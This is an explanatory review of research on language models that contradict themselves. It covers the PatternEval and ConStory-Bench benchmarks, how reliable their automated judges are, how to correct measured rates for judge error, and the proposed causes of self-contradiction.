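PatternEval has 2,415 prompts, of which 1,181 involve recognising or locating things in an image, 579 involve reading text or charts, and 655 require knowledge or reasoning. Wang and colleagues chose the prompts to provoke failures. They had models answer a large pool of prompts, looked for recurring faults (especially in difficult answers written without thinking), added similar prompts, and cut back the categories where answers hardly varied. They call the result a stress test and say it doesn't measure how common the faults are in ordinary use. Everyday rates are probably lower.

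They tested 25 model configurations from six families, each with and without thinking, which gives 50 contradiction rates. The mean is 2.74 percent, or about 1.6 percent excluding Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The median of all 50 is about 1.1 percent. Contradiction was the rarest of the four faults. Leaked reasoning, the most common, appeared in 12.75 percent of answers on average.

The table shows eight of the models. All figures are percentages of answers.

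| Model | Contradiction, no thinking | Contradiction, thinking | Leaked reasoning, no thinking | Leaked reasoning, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87 | 34.49 | 32.22 | 13.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.13 | 1.45 | 25.22 | 8.41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.66 | 0.17 | 25.71 | 2.98 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83 | 1.08 | 2.12 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 42.07 | 3.55 |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 0.71 | 1.63 | 24.28 | 2.84 |
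| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18 | 0.44 | 18.93 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Stronger models contradict themselves far less often. With thinking turned off, the rate for Qwen3.5 models falls from 26.87 percent at 0.8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) to 0.91 percent at 27 billion, then only slightly further to 0.66 percent at 397 billion. GPT-5.5's rates of 0.75 and 0.14 percent amount to about 18 and 3 answers out of 2,415. With counts that small, a few mistakes by the judge could double or halve a rate.

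Thinking lowered the contradiction rate for most models but raised it for Qwen3.5-0.8B, Kimi-K2.5 and Seed-1.6-Vision. The judge's instructions may explain part of the increase. As the first section described, a conflict inside leaked reasoning counts only as leakage. Models leak much more reasoning into their answers when thinking is off, so more contradictions go uncounted in that mode. Kimi-K2.5 leaked reasoning in 42 percent of its answers without thinking and under 4 percent with it. But the rule can't fully explain the increases, because Kimi-K2.6 leaked even more without thinking (47 percent), and thinking still lowered its contradiction rate from 0.54 to 0.27 percent. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking also reduced the share of correct answers, from 25 to 23 percent. A model that small may not reason well enough to benefit from thinking.

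Wang and colleagues found that longer answers were more likely to have at least one of the four faults, even among correct answers alone or incorrect answers alone. A wordy model may therefore contradict itself in a larger share of its answers than a terse one without doing so more often per sentence.

### How good PatternEval's judge is

To choose a judge, Wang and colleagues collected 2,500 answers from several versions of another model, Hy3-Vision, and had people label them. They then compared five judge models, testing some both with and without the image. They chose Seed-2.0-Pro with the image. Its precision on contradiction was 53.7 percent, so nearly half of the contradictions it reported were false alarms. Its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, was 62.5 percent. That implies a recall of about 75 percent, so it missed about a quarter of the real contradictions.

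None of the other judges had a higher F1 score on contradiction. The scores ranged from 56.1 to 62.5 percent, compared with 90.2 to 95.3 percent for leaked reasoning. Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" reveal leaked reasoning, while a contradiction may consist of two ordinary sentences far apart.

These figures come from testing the judge on an unusual set of answers. About 30 percent were cases on which three models had disagreed, which makes the set harder than a random sample and probably lowers precision. About 70 percent had at least one of the four faults according to those models, so real contradictions were probably more common than in the benchmark, which raises precision. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. Seed-2.0-Pro was also one of the 25 models tested, so it judged its own answers too.

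### ConStory-Bench: errors per 10,000 words

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built ConStory-Bench to test whether models stay consistent over thousands of words. They used the model o4-mini to turn stories and writing requests from seven public collections into 2,000 prompts, most of which ask for 8,000 to 10,000 words. In 751 prompts, the model being tested gets only a minimal plot. In the others, it continues an opening (432), expands an outline (422) or writes the middle of a story from its beginning and end (395).

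A program called ConStory-Checker then looks for errors. It uses o4-mini to scan each story five times, once for each broad category of error, and pull out suspicious passages. It compares these in pairs, labels each pair consistent or contradictory, and records the quotations and the reason for each contradiction. The score is an error density:

> density = errors in the story ÷ (words in the story ÷ 10,000)

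A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories. Scores ran from 0.113 for GPT-5-Reasoning to 3.664 for LongAlign-13B, an older model trained to handle long texts.

The averaging method greatly affects the scores because many models wrote far less than the prompts specified. A single error in a 500-word story gives it a density of 20, and that story counts as much in the average as one of 10,000 words. The last column of the table below instead divides a model's average number of errors by its average number of words, which weights every word equally.

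| Model | Published density | Average words | Errors per story | Density with equal weight per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 2.64 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 | 1.23 |

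LongAlign-13B has the worst published error density, but when every word counts equally, its density is half that of MiniMax-M1. GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's density is six times as high because its stories are much shorter. Li and colleagues add a second score to deal with short stories. It ranks the models on each prompt by words ÷ (1 + errors), so an error-free story of 8,000 words ranks above an error-free story of 800. But it also ranks a story of 18,000 words with one error above an error-free story of 8,000, so it measures productivity as much as consistency.

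The kind of prompt also affects the score. Most models had their highest density when they were given only a minimal plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.670 on those prompts and 0.387 when it continued an opening, so a benchmark with a different mix of these prompts would have given it a different overall score.

### Which of its errors are contradictions

ConStory-Checker looks for 19 types of error, and at least six are not contradictions. Three are shifts in narrative perspective, tone or writing style. The other three are abandoned plot elements, effects without a cause, and characters who fail to use an ability they have. If a story introduces a mysterious key and never mentions it again, the plot has a loose end, but no two statements conflict.

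Four more types usually qualify only in the looser sense: characters who know more than their background suggests, characters whose skills fluctuate without explanation, characters who break social norms without consequences, and outcomes out of proportion to their causes. The remaining nine, such as conflicting dates, ages, distances, names and eye colours, can meet the strict test.

Even under those headings, the checker can flag passages that are consistent. Li and colleagues publish five examples of its work, one per category, and three look like false alarms:

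- One narrator lives beneath "the crumbling ruins of a forgotten opera house" and later recalls a night when it was "alive with anticipation". That is a building in use and the same building years afterwards.
- Another narrator began hitchhiking at twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later mentions "about six years". Both are true if the later conversation takes place around 1996.
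- The checker reports a change from third person to first because one sentence describes a trembling cabin and another uses "I". A first-person narrator can describe a cabin.

The published scores don't count every contradiction, either. Wan and Chen (2026) reused the benchmark in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* and reported that the benchmark's released code counts the types of error found in a story. A story that gives three characters two birth years each would count as one error if the checker files all three contradictions under the same type, while a story that gives one character two birth years and two eye colours would count as two.

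### Length, position and uncertainty

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. The correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.973) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). Errors would grow faster than this if every pair of sentences were equally likely to conflict. Doubling a story's length would then quadruple the errors, because a story twice as long has about four times as many pairs.

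The checker may also miss more contradictions in longer stories. Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories of about 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, and it reported 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story, so the number per word fell as stories got longer. They concluded that the judge can't list every contradiction in so long a text, so they had it report only those that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking those words against everything before them. Measured this way, the number per word rose with length. GPT-5.6 Luna, writing chapter by chapter from a running summary, had 6.7 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of 10,000 words and 9.4 in stories of 100,000.

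Li and colleagues report that the original fact tends to appear 15 to 30 percent of the way through a story and the contradiction at 40 to 60 percent. Their average positions for the contradiction are somewhat earlier, between 34 and 49 percent for six of seven error types and 12 percent for the seventh, shifts in perspective. The distance between the two passages was largest for geography (31.0 percent of the story) and dates (29.7 percent) and smallest for perspective (4.7 percent). In a 9,000-word story, 30 percent is 2,700 words, so a check that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would miss most conflicts about places and dates.

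These averages are weaker evidence that errors cluster in the middle, because errors spread evenly through a story would also have an average position near the middle. If the two contradictory passages fell at random, the earlier would on average be a third of the way through and the later two thirds, so the observed contradictions come sooner than they would by chance. Either models tend to contradict themselves early, or the checker is better at catching conflicts near the start. The average positions for GPT-5-Reasoning are based on few cases, because its roughly 180 errors in 1,990 stories were spread over many types.

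The last measurement is entropy, which is how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 0.47 bits. Li and colleagues calculated the average entropy per token for two open models, both in the passages with errors and in the stories as a whole. For Qwen3-30B, it was 1.28 bits in the passages with errors and 1.14 overall, or 12 percent higher. For Qwen3-4B, it was 1.28 and 1.07, or 19 percent higher.

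They suggest that a system could check its own work whenever entropy rises above some threshold. The comparison doesn't show how well that would work. Errors often involve names, numbers and dates, and the model may be less certain about those even when it gets them right. A fairer baseline would be correct sentences containing the same kinds of detail. Entropy values for correct and incorrect passages could also overlap a great deal despite an average difference of 12 or 19 percent, in which case a threshold would flag many correct passages and miss many wrong ones.

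### How good ConStory-Checker is

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each of the five categories. The checker reported 622 errors, including 550 of the deliberate ones. Its precision was 0.884 and its recall 0.550. Recall was lowest for style, at 0.35, and between 0.57 and 0.63 for the other categories.

Two professional web novelists read the same stories. According to the paper's text, they found 171 of the planted errors, or 17.1 percent, but its results table gives an average of 138.5, or 13.9 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, the checker found at least three times as many. But the writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have spent long on each, and a careful editor might find many more errors.

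### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a checker's precision and recall are known, there is a simple way to correct its count. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the errors it missed. In the validation test, 622 × 0.884 ÷ 0.550 gives back the 1,000 planted errors. For GPT-5-Reasoning's density, the same calculation gives

> 0.113 × 0.884 ÷ 0.550 ≈ 0.18 errors per 10,000 words.

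This is only a rough figure, because planted errors differ from accidental ones. A model told to insert a contradiction will probably make it fairly definite, so the checker may miss more of the subtle conflicts that arise by accident. The validation stories also had far more errors, with five planted in each, while the checker found 0.09 per story in GPT-5-Reasoning's work. Precision tends to fall as real cases become rarer, as it did for the program in the previous section that searched Wikipedia articles.

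The false alarms show that the validation figures transfer poorly to other stories. In validation, the checker raised 72 false alarms in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story, though some may have been real errors that the model made without being told to. The checker reported only 0.09 errors per story in total for GPT-5-Reasoning, so that model's stories evidently set off far fewer false alarms. Nobody knows what share of those reported errors were false alarms.

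A small test on stories without planted errors suggests instead that the published figure is too high. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares the benchmark's automatic judge with human readers on 36 stories. The judge reported eight errors. The readers confirmed four of them and found one that the judge had missed. Correcting for this precision of 50 percent and recall of 80 percent would lower the published figure from 0.113 to about 0.07. Eight reports are too few to settle the matter, and the stories came from different writing systems. Still, the true figure could be above or below the published one.

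For a yes-or-no rate such as PatternEval's, statisticians use a correction that doesn't require precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which is equivalent to:

> true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of consistent answers that the judge wrongly flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating this rate and recall from answers labelled by people, and reporting a margin of error. The published figures for PatternEval include recall but not the false-alarm rate, which strongly affects the result. With a recall of 75 percent, the mean contradiction rate of 2.74 percent falls to 2.4 percent if the judge wrongly flags 1 in 100 consistent answers, and to 1.0 percent if it wrongly flags 2 in 100.

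Neither value can apply to every model. The judge flagged only 0.14 percent of GPT-5.5's answers with thinking, so it can't have wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, and the formula would give a rate below zero. False alarms must be more common on some models' answers than on others', perhaps because muddled answers are harder to judge correctly. Each model would therefore need its own labelled sample. Even with one, the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one, according to work in epidemiology cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

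Very low rates call for the most caution. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults, and concluded that a rate near zero from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate. PatternEval's judge caught about three quarters of the contradictions in its labelled sample. But if stronger models make subtler mistakes, the judge may catch fewer of theirs, which would exaggerate the gap between weak and strong models. That is unlikely to explain all of a gap as wide as 26.87 percent against 0.75 percent.

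### Newer models and different judges

The models in the original ConStory-Bench study date from 2025 or earlier. Wan and Chen tested two newer models on 100 of its prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. When the models wrote about 10,000 words in one go, GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.4 types of error per 10,000 words and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.2. Counting every reported contradiction gave 8.0 and 9.3. About 13 percent of the reports for GPT-5.6 Luna and 14 percent of those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash belonged to the six types that are not contradictions.

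GPT-5.6 Luna's figure of 5.4 is nearly fifty times GPT-5-Reasoning's 0.113, but the judge and its instructions had changed, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model is less consistent. The instructions limited the judge to reporting conflicts that appear after a marker in the text. When Wan and Chen put the marker before every chapter of 20 stories, the judge reported nearly three times as many errors as it did without the marker, with about the same precision.

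Wan and Chen also planted 120 explicit contradictions in stories of various lengths, and their judge flagged every one, even when the two statements were 100,000 words apart. It was much less reliable on 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict. It flagged a quarter of these as the type of contradiction being tested and 79 percent as some kind of error, mostly a change of style caused by the inserted sentences. It also listed each planted contradiction under about four types on average, so both of its counts overstate the number of separate mistakes.

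Two studies scored DeepSeek-V4-Flash with different judges, which allows a more direct comparison. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for keeping stories consistent, followed the benchmark's original procedure and found a density of 1.07 when the model wrote on its own, against 6.2 in the other study. The prompts differed, and the stories were about half as long, but neither difference seems enough to explain a sixfold gap. *MUSE* (2026) uses another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the models it tests. These scores can rank models tested with the same judge and prompts, but they can't show whether models have improved from one study to the next.

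The *ConWriter* tests also used only 20 stories per target length. In one set, GPT-5.4-nano had an error density of exactly zero. Its 20 stories came to about 83,000 words. If the checker found 0.36 errors per 10,000 words of a model's writing in the long run, it would still find none in a sample of that size about one time in twenty. The zero is therefore compatible with a density three times GPT-5-Reasoning's.

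## How contradictions arise while a model is writing

At least six things can lead a model to contradict itself partway through a text, and several can contribute to the same contradiction. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing something in a model or its prompt and seeing the answer change, while others are supported only by examples and a plausible explanation.

### Facts the model is unsure of

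Suppose a model is writing a biography of Edith Marlow, the invented librarian, and has learned little about her. When it reaches her birth year, it gives 1898 a probability of 0.40, 1901 a probability of 0.35 and 1904 a probability of 0.25. If the software drew the year twice, independently, the two draws would agree with a probability of

> 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

and differ 65.5 percent of the time.

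Real texts contradict themselves far less often than that, because the model takes in its own earlier words. Once it has written 1898, that year is in its context and normally becomes by far the most likely choice at the next mention. But suppose the model ignores the earlier year 2 percent of the time and draws again. Each later mention then has a chance of 0.02 × 0.655, or about 1.3 percent, of conflicting with the first. Over 20 later mentions, the chance of at least one conflict is

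> 1 − (1 − 0.0131)²⁰ ≈ 0.23

or about 23 percent. A biography may never repeat a birth year 20 times, but every age and anniversary depends on it too. If the model had known the year well and given it a probability of 0.98, the same lapses would have caused a conflict in fewer than 2 percent of biographies. The contradiction needs both an uncertain fact and a lapse.

There is good evidence that models give different answers when the surrounding text changes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models on 3,000 factual questions, asking each question once alone and once in a request for five facts about the same topic. Nearly every model was right in one format and wrong in the other for 22 to 27 percent of the questions. The models changed their answers more often than this, because two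 different wrong answers counted as a match. The software always chose the most likely token, so turning off random sampling would not prevent this kind of contradiction.

However, the two answers came from separate replies, so the mismatches resemble resampled contradictions. They show that a model's preferred answer can shift with the context, but not how often both answers appear in the same text. The same limitation applies to *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), which reports different dates for one event among other inconsistencies.

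This cause is likely when a finished text contradicts itself about an arbitrary detail of an obscure subject, such as a minor figure's birth year, and nothing else in the text depends on that detail.

### Conflicting facts learned in training

A model can also learn two conflicting answers to the same question and might give either one. Its training text might have included a parish register that gives Marlow's birth year as 1898 and an obituary that gives 1901. *Where Knowledge Collides*, by Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, studies what happens inside a model in this situation.

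The researchers created short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had one biography, and half had two that were identical except for the person's university or employer. They trained four small models on the whole set. They also trained a copy of each model without the second biographies, so that it learned only one answer for each person. Then they had the models complete sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

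A language model is a stack of layers, each revising the output of the one below. A technique called the logit lens converts the state after any layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, both versions of the model became more certain at the same pace until layer 40 of 48. After that, the version with consistent training approached complete certainty, while the other version's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose towards 1. (If the unit is bits, an even split between two answers would give an entropy of 1.) The other three models followed the same pattern, with the conflict appearing in the last few layers.

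To test which components determined the answer, the researchers took internal values from a run that produced one university and copied them into a run that would have produced the other. Copying a single layer's attention values changed the answer in at best 24 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL, and in 63 to 73 percent for the other three models. Amplifying attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, was more effective. Amplifying the 30 heads that most favoured the losing answer made the model give that answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases, and in 48 to 78 percent when the facts were about real people and events.

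The researchers also looked for heads that settle conflicts regardless of the fact involved. They found no clear sign of any, and suggest that separate groups of components retrieve the two facts and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. This would explain how both answers could appear in one text. For example, a sentence about Marlow's childhood might lead the model to give the year from the register, while a sentence about her retirement might lead it to give the year from the obituary.

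That last step is an inference, because the models filled in one blank at a time, with none of their own earlier answers in the context. The researchers also introduced the conflicts through extra training, even for the real people and events, and conflicts that a model learns from ordinary training text may work differently.

A reader can sometimes recognise this cause by looking up both values. If each appears in a reputable source, the model may well have learned both. If nobody has ever published one of them, that value is more likely a guess.

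### Failing to use an earlier statement

The 2 percent in the Marlow calculation stands for moments when the first birth year is still in the context but the model doesn't use it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, studied such lapses in long conversations. They gave seven models constraints, such as a format, a role or a fact to remember, and checked whether the models still applied them in later turns. Success rates ranged from 62.4 to 100 percent. When a model failed, they separately tested whether it could recall the constraint, and it could in 88.6 percent of failures. Excluding one model that did much worse than the rest, the figure was 84.4 percent.

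These constraints came from the conversation's setup, and a model might treat its own claims differently. But the same kind of failure would explain how a model could make a character a vegetarian in chapter one and have her order a steak in chapter nine, yet still answer correctly when asked what she eats.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested when a model follows an earlier statement, using prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the real one. The distance between the statement and the question had no consistent effect. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between them raised the rate at which one model followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. In other model families, the same prose lowered the rate by as much as 28 or 39 percentage points.

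Two other changes had more consistent effects. All 31 models followed the false statement more often when it was expanded into a passage of about 120 tokens. In the one family with a full reported comparison, models of nearly all sizes followed it less often when a list of other countries' capitals came between the statement and the model's response. If the same holds for a model's own statements, it is less likely to contradict a fact that the text elaborates on than one mentioned once among many similar facts.

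In these tests, the statement in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned. A model's own first statement usually agrees with what it learned, so no such conflict arises unless that statement was an unlikely draw. If the Marlow biography opens with 1904, the least likely of the three years, a fresh draw will give a different year 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it opens with 1898.

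Longer texts give a model more chances to contradict itself. In ConStory-Bench, conflicting dates and places were separated by about 30 percent of the story's length on average. It is less clear whether the rate of contradictions also rises with length. Wan and Chen found more contradictions per word in longer stories, but in the *ConWriter* tests, Li and colleagues found that some models had a lower error density in stories four times as long. They caution that this doesn't mean long stories are easier, because the result also depends on the model and the plot, and the sample was small.

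When this is the cause, the model has typically replaced an unusual fact, mentioned once much earlier in the text, with a more ordinary one. The steak is an example, because most characters in fiction eat meat.

### Answering before working it out

A model may contradict itself when a user asks for the answer first and the explanation second. If the question takes several steps, the model has to write the answer before it has written any of them, and the explanation may then reach a different answer.

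*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) gives an example in which Claude answered a question correctly when it reasoned first but incorrectly when it gave the answer first. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three sets of math problems. On a set of school problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by about two thirds, to roughly 23 percent, when it had to answer first.

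They compared it with LLaDA, a diffusion model. Such a model starts with a blank text of fixed length and fills in the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they are. On the school problems, LLaDA did almost as well when the answer had to appear first on the page. The researchers found out why by tracking when it settled each token. For simple sums, it fixed the answer after about 10 of 256 steps. For the hardest formulas, it fixed the answer at about step 203, after filling in much of the working, though it still got all but one of these problems wrong. When they forced it to write from left to right, it fixed even the hardest answers by about step 13.

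These experiments show that answering first causes wrong answers. The text contradicts itself if the model then works out the right result and leaves both answers in place, but not if it writes an explanation that fits the mistake.

### Defending the mistake

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that older models usually did the second. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The models had to determine whether a number is prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. More than 95 percent of replies began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right 39.9 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6 percent.

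The models gave a justification for every wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9685, and 9677 is prime.) In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When the researchers presented the false justifications separately, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

The reply about 9677 is wrong throughout, but its answer and explanation agree. The conflict appears only when someone asks again, so it is a resampled contradiction. Using that 87 percent as a contradiction rate would be misleading, because the main fault in those replies is that they stay consistent with a mistake.

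Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and cut the error rates on the other two tasks to at most 10 percent on one and 30 percent on the other. When GPT-4 erred, it still made claims it would reject if asked about them separately in about 95 percent of cases. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, changed little.

Newer studies also find that models are more likely to make an error after earlier errors. In the tests by ul Islam and colleagues, accuracy fell from 45 to 24 percent after three wrong answers in a row. That comparison is weak, because half of the topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a run of errors may only mean that the topic was obscure. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reduced this problem by separately analyzing responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and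 the effect remained. In the main comparison, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters, though the larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. These errors are also not the same as contradictions, since a series of false claims can be consistent.

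Models may let their mistakes stand partly because they are worse at correcting their own text than someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and reports a rate of 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the rate averages 64.5 percent across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3 percent. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't do so unprompted.

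A model's blind spot for its own mistakes can prevent a contradiction or leave one uncorrected. If the model writes that 9677 is not prime and never rechecks the claim, its later text will stay consistent with it, unless it happens to write that 9677 has no factors other than 1 and itself. In that case, the model will leave both statements in the text.

### Reasoning that doesn't support the answer

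*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of such mismatches. The researchers gave three models short sentences, such as "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt," and asked whom or what a word in each sentence referred to. In one reply, the model said that the farmer brought the dirt and then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. This is a contradiction because "she" is the person who brought the dirt.

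The table shows how often Liu and colleagues found what they call self-contradictory reasoning. Each figure is the average percentage over three sets of 50 questions.

| Model | Worked examples in prompt | Answer first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 39 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | Six | 25 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 38 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 34 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 9 | 30 |
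| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 5 | 6 |

Putting the reasoning first made little difference overall, which seems to count against the idea that answering early causes contradictions. But the term covers three things, including right answers with bad reasoning, where no two statements need conflict. For example, a model might say that "she" must be the farmer merely because the pronoun is feminine.

Liu and colleagues sorted a larger sample by type, which allows a stricter estimate. In 353 sentences that run against gender stereotypes, they counted 129 cases for GPT-3.5 (37 percent) and 163 for Mistral 7B (46 percent). Excluding right answers with bad reasoning lowers these shares to about 9 and 32 percent of all replies. These are still upper limits, because the reasoning in many of the remaining replies is correct but doesn't reach a conclusion. All three models are now very old, and the figures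 are mainly of historical interest.

Models with a thinking mode can also reason correctly and answer incorrectly. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had a simulated user challenge a model's answer eight times without offering new evidence. In one example, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model again reasons that the answer is C but replies D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still supported the right one about half the time. With thinking turned off, this happened in 13 to 15 percent of such switches.

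Thinking also made the switches rarer, at 12.0 percent compared with 30.1 percent without it on one of the sets. Multiplying the two rates gives a mismatch of about 6 percent with thinking and 4 percent without, a much smaller difference than the one between the headline figures. With thinking, the reasoning is in a separate channel, so the reply itself may contain no contradiction. Gemma-4-31B, which reasoned within its reply, had a correct chain of reasoning in 19 to 22 percent of its switches. Those replies do contradict themselves, but there were few of them.

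The reasoning a model writes may not determine its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares pairs of responses in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The reasoning in those pairs was 96 percent as similar as the reasoning in pairs that reached the same conclusion, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found something similar in small models that read images, after training that rewarded correct answers and the right format. The reasoning failed to support the answer in 8 to 16 percent of responses from the best of four models. When the two disagreed, the answer was more often right than the reasoning, so the model must often have reached it some other way. (The figures include responses whose reasoning reached no identifiable answer, which probably explains a rate of 100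 percent for the smallest model on one set of puzzles.)

To spot this kind of contradiction, a reader can cover the stated answer, follow the working to its end and compare the two.

### Drafts left in the answer

A model that writes from left to right cannot delete earlier text as a person can. If it changes its answer partway through, both versions remain, and the text contradicts itself unless the model also writes that the first was wrong.

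*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) describes a model that was asked which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The model answered that it was the Oder and added, in the same sentence, that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. The paper proposes that a model can't take back a word but can respond to what it has just written. This explanation fits the example, but it is a hypothesis based on a single sentence.

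Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reconsider. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes models that reach a correct result, verify it and keep reasoning until they contradict it. The paper attributes this to training that teaches models to check an answer but not to stop once the check succeeds.

PatternEval's contradiction rates don't show how common this cause is, because Wang and colleagues count such drafts as leaked reasoning instead.

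This cause is the easiest to recognise because the two statements usually appear close together, often with "wait", "actually" or "let me check" between them. The model normally settles on the later statement, though in the overthinking examples the earlier one was right.

### Sources copied side by side

When a system retrieves both the parish register and the obituary, the model may take Marlow's birth year from whichever document is most relevant to the sentence it is writing. It could then give the register's year in the paragraph about her family and the obituary's year in the paragraph about her career. Without attribution, the model presents both years as its own claims. A summary can contradict itself in the same way if its source document does.

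Each step of this explanation has some support. Documents disagree, models often fail to acknowledge it, and the experiments with false capitals show that a passage supporting an answer makes a model more likely to give that answer. But the model gives only one answer at a time in those experiments, so they don't show how often it would copy one year into the third paragraph of a text and a different year into the eighth.

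Footnotes can reveal this cause if the conflicting statements cite different documents and each matches its source. Without footnotes, a reader may notice that the two passages use different spellings, units or names for the same thing.

### Does uncertainty cause the errors?

Li and colleagues found higher entropy in passages with errors in ConStory-Bench. This seems to support the first explanation, that models contradict themselves where they are unsure. But the entropy may be higher simply because those passages contain more names and numbers.

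An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose names and numbers have an average entropy of 1.6 bits and all other words 1.0 bits, whether or not the model gets them right. If names and numbers make up 10 percent of the whole text and 30 percent of the passages with errors, the averages are

> whole text: 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.06 bits
>
> passages with errors: 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.18 bits

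The second is 11 percent higher, close to the 12 percent Li and colleagues measured in the larger of their two models. In this example, the model is no less certain when it makes an error than when it gets the same kind of detail right.

Some of the uncertainty may also result from the contradiction rather than cause it. A contradiction may leave the model with a context that supports two continuations, which would raise the entropy of the words that follow.

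Chakrabarti tracked entropy token by token. It rose sharply at the start of an unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. The model's probabilities also diverged from those of a larger reference model, and that gap took three to five tokens to halve. Entropy can therefore fall again soon after a false claim, while the model is still continuing from it. Average entropy is a poor guide to where errors continue, and a contradiction that follows from an earlier mistake might not raise it at all. Showing that the initial rise is specific to false claims would also require knowing how much entropy rises at the start of true ones.

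In ConStory-Bench, stories with more errors of fact also tended to have more errors of character (a correlation of 0.30), setting (0.26) and timeline (0.18). Errors of style showed almost no link with the others. A shared weakness, such as losing track of who is where, would produce this pattern, but so would differences in length, since longer stories have more room for most kinds of error.

### Which causes researchers have tested

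The evidence is strongest for answering too early, because accuracy dropped when researchers put the answer before the reasoning and changed nothing else. For conflicting facts learned in training, the evidence is that changing particular components inside the model changed its answer. The evidence that models neglect earlier statements comes from controlled changes to prompts. In all three cases, the experiments establish part of the process, but it is mostly an inference that this process leads to two conflicting statements in one text.

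The explanation based on uncertain facts combines simple arithmetic with evidence that answers vary between separate replies, but nobody has measured the 2 percent lapse rate assumed in the example. Abandoned drafts have clear examples, but no experiment isolates them as the cause. The explanation based on unattributed sources is the most speculative.

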